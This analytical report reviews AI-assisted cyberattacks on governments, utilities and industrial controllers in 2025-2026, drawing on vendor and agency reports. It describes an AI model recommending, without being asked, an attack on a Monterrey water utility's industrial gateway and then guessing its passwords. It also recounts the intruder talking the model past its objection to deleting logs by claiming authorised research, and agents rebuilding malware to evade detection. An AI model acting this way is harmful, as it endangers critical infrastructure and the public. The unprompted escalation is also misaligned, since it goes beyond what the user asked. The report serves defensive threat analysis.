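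GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly governments, diplomats, defence bodies and drone manufacturers in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It used AI at every stage, from setting up phishing sites to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its agents also monitored whether security products could detect its malware. When one did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. Hackers have always replaced tools that defenders learned to recognise, but this took skilled people time. Anthropic thinks automation could, at least in theory, let capable groups do it faster than defenders can respond.

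The group also broke into systems that ordinary people depend on. It compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests' traffic to infect their devices. It accessed live camera streams, and it stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority. These intrusions were for espionage, and Anthropic reported no attempt to disrupt a physical process.

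GTG-10007's link to a state is less clear. Anthropic describes it as an espionage operation by Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group collected foreign military and policy documents in line with state intelligence priorities, but Anthropic did not say that a government directed it. The group may have been working for a state, hoping to sell to one, or both.

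The group targeted about 50 organisations. Anthropic lists energy among their sectors, but the confirmed break-ins it describes were at an education-technology company and a retailer. The group also retrieved citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency, which is hard to reconcile with the report's statement that the group concentrated its hands-on hacking exclusively on victims in China. The group's automated systems may have obtained the records, but Anthropic does not explain.

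GTG-10007's research into vulnerabilities may matter more to utilities than its list of targets. Its agents took apart the software of network and security devices, suggested possible flaws, wrote programs to exploit them and tested these on copies of the products, even while the operators were away. One automated process produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the manufacturer) in a month. Anthropic calls them possible, so some may have been false alarms, but it reports that the group used its own lab to confirm several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Such devices often protect the edge of a company's network, so a hacker with a working exploit for one would not need a default password to get in.

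Another state-linked case in the report does involve industrial equipment. GTG-30005, a group linked to Iran, had Claude compile known flaws in systems used aboard ships, including satellite terminals and industrial control products, as part of its work on targeting US naval forces. Anthropic reported no attempt to exploit the flaws, so this was reconnaissance, much like CyberAv3ngers' questions to ChatGPT two years earlier.

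### The spread to criminals and individuals

In November 2025, Anthropic warned that less experienced and less well-funded groups could now potentially run attacks like GTG-1002's. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that the method had spread to every class of hacker it investigated. Some had built their own frameworks, while others used free ones such as PentAGI, which provide much of the same functionality. The hackers had used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models.

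A single French-speaking hacktivist went after 42 political organisations, media outlets and related targets in Europe, and broke into at least 14. Suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into an energy company and claimed they could remotely control the current of electric-vehicle chargers in customers' homes. If the claim is true, they came closer to physical equipment than any of the state hackers in Anthropic's reports. Anthropic did not confirm the claim or report that they had changed any charger's settings.

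This spread makes attribution harder. A campaign against dozens of organisations once suggested a well-funded team, and so quite possibly a state. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable sign of who is responsible. Investigators at a utility would have to rely more on other evidence, such as the hackers' infrastructure and what they seemed to want.

Humans still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. Some processes ran without supervision, including GTG-10007's scheduled collection of documents and GTG-20006's renewal of stolen access. More autonomous operations were not always more harmful, as Anthropic found that a person had directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins.

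## Evidence from attacked utilities and industrial controllers

### The Monterrey water utility

In late February 2026, the security firm Gambit recovered a large amount of material from a series of break-ins at Mexican government organisations. The intruder had also attacked the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area. Gambit asked Dragos, a firm that specialises in industrial system security, to help analyse that intrusion. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 recovered files, mostly hacking scripts that a model had written.

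The material included the intruder's own tools. It showed that Anthropic's Claude had planned the intrusion and developed the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models had analysed the collected data and turned it into structured reports in Spanish.

Claude's main tool was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for tasks such as collecting passwords and searching databases. The techniques were all publicly known. Claude revised the program throughout the intrusion as parts of it failed, and Dragos thinks this reduced days or weeks of development to hours. The intruder got Claude to cooperate by presenting the work as a hunt for software bugs, according to SC Media. Claude objected to requests to delete logs, but the intruder overcame this by claiming to be doing authorised security research.

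The intruder broke into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server running vNode, an industrial gateway that passes data between control systems and office computers. The server also had a web page for monitoring and controlling equipment. The intruder had not asked about industrial systems, but Claude identified the gateway, classified it as a valuable target because of its link to critical infrastructure, and recommended attacking it.

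The login page required only a single password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation and compiled lists of likely default and utility-specific passwords. It then ran two rounds of automated guessing, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Every guess failed, and the intruder went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence of access to the control systems. The attack therefore got into office IT but not into operational technology (OT).

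To Dragos, the most important part of the case is that Claude recognized the gateway without being prompted. In its summary of the full report, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, the company argues that far more hackers know office networks than know industrial systems, and that a model can now point the larger group towards industrial targets. The evidence supports a modest version of this argument. An intruder could have learned what vNode does by looking up the name, but might not look up every name on a long list of servers, whereas Claude in effect did. Dragos writes that the same work takes considerably longer by hand, but gives no figures.

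Dragos also argues that firewalls, software updates and password changes are no longer enough on their own, and that utilities need to monitor their control networks, a service Dragos sells. In Monterrey, though, the intruder seems to have failed only because Claude's lists did not include the right password.

Nobody has publicly identified the intruder. Dragos found no overlap with any group it tracks, and the main clue is the intruder's consistent use of Spanish. The case shows what a model can do for an intruder, but it is not evidence about state hackers. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, has described later attacks on Mexican ministries and on water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. It tracks these attacks as criminal activity, and the hackers also used language models. Unit 42 mentions Gambit's findings but does not say that the same people attacked Monterrey.

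Unit 42's case also shows a limit to how much models help unskilled hackers. After failing several times to copy a network's password database, the hackers apparently got a workaround from a model. But they then left their own server open to the internet, and investigators found their scripts and prompt history on it.

### Scripts for Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against the Siemens S7 series, a widely used family of PLCs. Their warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (AA26-231A), describes attacks on controllers that are connected to the internet or poorly separated from it. As at Aliquippa, the hackers could reach some of these devices without going through an office network.

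The agencies report that the hackers use internet scanning services to find the controllers and exploit default or weak passwords. They use AI to write programs that rely on a free software library for communicating with Siemens devices. The programs look like legitimate monitoring tools but can read and change a controller's memory, settings and ladder logic. The hackers have mainly targeted manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial buildings.

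The agencies infer from this pattern that the hackers are probably studying their targets and improving their tools so they can disrupt infrastructure later. The disguise fits this explanation, because it is more useful to someone who wants to stay unnoticed for months than to someone who wants to stop a pump today. But people who intended to sell the tools, or access to the controllers, might behave much the same way.

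It is unclear how far the hackers got. The agencies' summary mentions only reconnaissance and the development of capabilities, and a later passage describes the hackers as preparing to make changes to controllers. But the list of observed techniques includes writing to data blocks, the parts of a controller's memory that hold values its program uses. The agencies do not say whether the hackers did this on working equipment or in a test. If they did it at a working plant, the attack reached the fourth stage, a change to a controller. The advisory reports no physical effect and lists accidents and equipment damage only as possible consequences.

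The agencies also do not name the model or explain how they know that a model wrote the scripts. Analysts may have recognised the style of the code, as Google's did in the criminal case of May 2026, or the NSA may have intelligence that it cannot publish. Five agencies signed the advisory, which is somewhat reassuring, but they may all have relied on the same evidence.

The agencies say AI is "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time that such tools require, but they offer no measurement. A competent programmer could write a similar script without a model, because the free library already handles communication with the controller. CyberAv3ngers had asked ChatGPT for a comparable program by 2024, and OpenAI concluded then that its models had added little. In 2026, however, the agencies describe hackers who rapidly revise such scripts and test them against particular controllers. A model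 probably helps most with this repetitive work, and it would help non-programmers more than programmers.

The advisory does not name an attacker, and Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, calls the hackers unidentified. But the security company Anomali (2026) lists CyberAv3ngers as the group behind the activity, next to its summary of the advisory. The attribution is a reasonable guess because the group has attacked exposed PLCs for years, but readers could easily mistake it for a US government finding.

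### CyberAv3ngers and the refrigeration attacks

CyberAv3ngers had become more dangerous since Aliquippa. Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) describes a sustained campaign against water, wastewater and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. Unit 42, which worked with Siemens on the research, found that the group had progressed from putting messages on operators' screens to manipulating safety controls. Between February 2025 and August 2026, the group went from attacking one manufacturer's equipment to attacking several, according to The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign* (2026). It still depended on devices that their owners had left exposed to the internet.

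The most destructive attack linked to the group took place in France. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) reports that on 11 and 12 October 2026, hackers changed the defrost settings on refrigeration controllers at more than 700 shops. The hackers aimed to spoil food by making the units heat and defrost continuously, according to The Hacker News. The attack caused fires, damaged equipment and destroyed food worth an estimated tens of millions of euros. Its physical effects were far larger than those of the 2023 attacks. A broader wave of attacks across Europe followed in November.

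France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a unit of the IRGC's cyber command. The threat-intelligence firm Recorded Future believes that CyberAv3ngers, which it calls GreenJuliett, is probably part of that unit. It thinks the group or an affiliate was probably behind both European waves, but has not linked the group's servers to the attacks on refrigeration equipment.

In November 2026, Recorded Future also published evidence that the group was adding AI to its own systems. The researchers had found a configuration for LiteLLM, a free program that gives users access to several AI models through one interface. They found chat applications set up for Persian speakers nearby. Servers that the group uses to hide its location had also communicated with servers hosting Claude.

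This is weaker evidence than a record of prompts. Recorded Future judged only that the group's operators likely used the systems where it found LiteLLM. Many software developers use the same program for ordinary work, and hackers could use it to translate documents as easily as to write attack code. The traffic shows contact with servers that host Claude, but not what anyone asked it. Recorded Future stressed that it had not confirmed any specific misuse of Claude. IntelFusions' headline, that the hackers have added AI to their "attack workflow", is more definite than these findings justify.

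In late November, the researchers found active infrastructure linked to the group. A Recorded Future analyst described the infrastructure as "primed for use" (Sabin, 2026, *Iran's hackers are building out an AI arsenal*). The researchers saw no new targeting from it and had not established whether the group was preparing another attack, or whether AI played any part in the attacks on European refrigeration systems.

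In 2024, OpenAI could interrupt the group's work by banning its accounts, but with a gateway to several models, the group could switch after a ban to another company's model or to one running on its own computers. The group's interests also seem to be widening. Between August and October, systems linked to it targeted Israel and five Gulf and neighbouring Arab countries, scanning or trying to exploit a type of firewall that often protects industrial networks. Breaching these firewalls would give the group a way to reach controllers that are not directly on the internet.

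### The FBI's warning about autonomous frameworks

In the autumn of 2026, US officials also began warning about free software that turns a model into a hacking agent. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), dated 5 December, describes attacks since at least October that used ARTEX and similar frameworks. According to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026), the FBI writes "super intelligence" because an executive order requires the term in place of "artificial intelligence".

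The FBI warns of campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors, but it counts government and law enforcement among them. It describes techniques for finding login pages, guessing passwords, and probing email and cloud services. These target office IT, and none involves an industrial controller. The FBI does not attribute the attacks to a state.

The report gives other organisations a long list of internet addresses to check and several signs that an AI agent is at work. An agent acts quickly, changes a failed request and tries again, and immediately uses any password it discovers. An ordinary script is also fast, but it rarely adapts to an unexpected error. Some ARTEX traffic contains the word "artex", though the FBI notes that hackers may change such labels.

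IntelFusions reports that Recorded Future counted 1,506 servers running ARTEX, a security-testing tool, on 21 October and 2,978 on 19 November. These figures show how quickly people have adopted the tool, but not how many attacks they have carried out with it, and some of the servers may belong to legitimate testers. Records from one exposed server show that an agent had issued about 7,000 commands and recorded 54 findings.

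The danger for a utility is that an agent in its office network might identify a route to the control systems, as Claude did in Monterrey. Neither the FBI nor IntelFusions describes a case in which ARTEX did this. CISA said in early December that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them at critical infrastructure organisations, but Skinner's account gives no details of the victims.

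### Why attacks increased in 2026

AI may have contributed to the rise in industrial attacks by supplying expertise that hackers lacked. Many hackers can break into an office network, but few know how a particular pump or refrigeration system works. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that this lack of knowledge has limited the number of attacks, and that a model that can recognise an industrial gateway and explain why it matters removes the limit. According to Sabin, an Israeli incident responder told NPR that AI seemed to be helping Iranian hackers learn how to manipulate refrigeration equipment. That is a first-hand impression, but a hacker's success with unfamiliar equipment does not show where the knowledge came from.

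The industrial-security company Claroty has the most concrete evidence. It used AI to reproduce six months of manual research on refrigeration equipment from Danfoss, one of the makes that the hackers attacked in France. Sean Tufts, a senior technologist at the company, told Sabin that the work took 28 minutes and cost about $6. If the test was fair, a small group could now study dozens of products instead of the one or two it might have managed before.

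The test calls for caution, partly because Claroty sells protection against such attacks. Its staff also already knew what the manual research had found, which made it easier to ask the right questions and recognise a correct answer. Sabin does not say whether any of that research was public. If it was, the model might have looked it up. The test also covered research on a product, whereas a successful attack requires access to a particular site and, for more complicated plants, knowledge of how its owner has set it up. French shops were unusually easy targets in this respect because the same settings change worked at hundreds of them.

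Tufts thinks politics explains more of the increase than AI does. Fortune (2026) reported that by early March 2026, Iran was in open military conflict with the United States and Israel, and a US airstrike had killed its supreme leader. In Tufts's view, Iranian hackers have since "taken the gloves off". Over the summer, suspected Iranian hackers attacked American water treatment systems and refrigeration equipment in shops on military bases. US officials are investigating possible Iranian links to attacks on as many as 50 commercial ships.

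The choice of victims supports Tufts' view. Most are in countries that Iran is fighting or wants to deter, and Persian-language commentary presented the attack in France as a warning to Europe not to join the war. The hackers could already attack exposed controllers in 2023, so the main change in 2026 may have been in their willingness to cause damage.

The war cannot explain everything, however, because CyberAv3ngers began attacking several manufacturers' equipment in early 2025, a year before the open conflict of 2026. Before those attacks, the group had asked ChatGPT about a range of products. AI may have helped it learn them faster, although a state-backed group could also have learned them by buying devices and reading manuals. Recorded Future (2026) judged in July that AI had very likely sped up Iran's existing capabilities and had not created new ones. The firm's Alexander Leslie similarly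 told Cybersecurity Dive that AI had shortened the distance between intent and action without making Iran a fundamentally different cyber power.

If AI, rather than the war, were the main cause, hackers with no stake in the war should also be attacking industrial systems more often. The Monterrey intruder is one such hacker, but a single failed attempt does not establish a trend. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, another industrial-security company, told Sabin that his firm had seen more probing of industrial equipment on the internet, but that it was hard to tell how much was due to AI.
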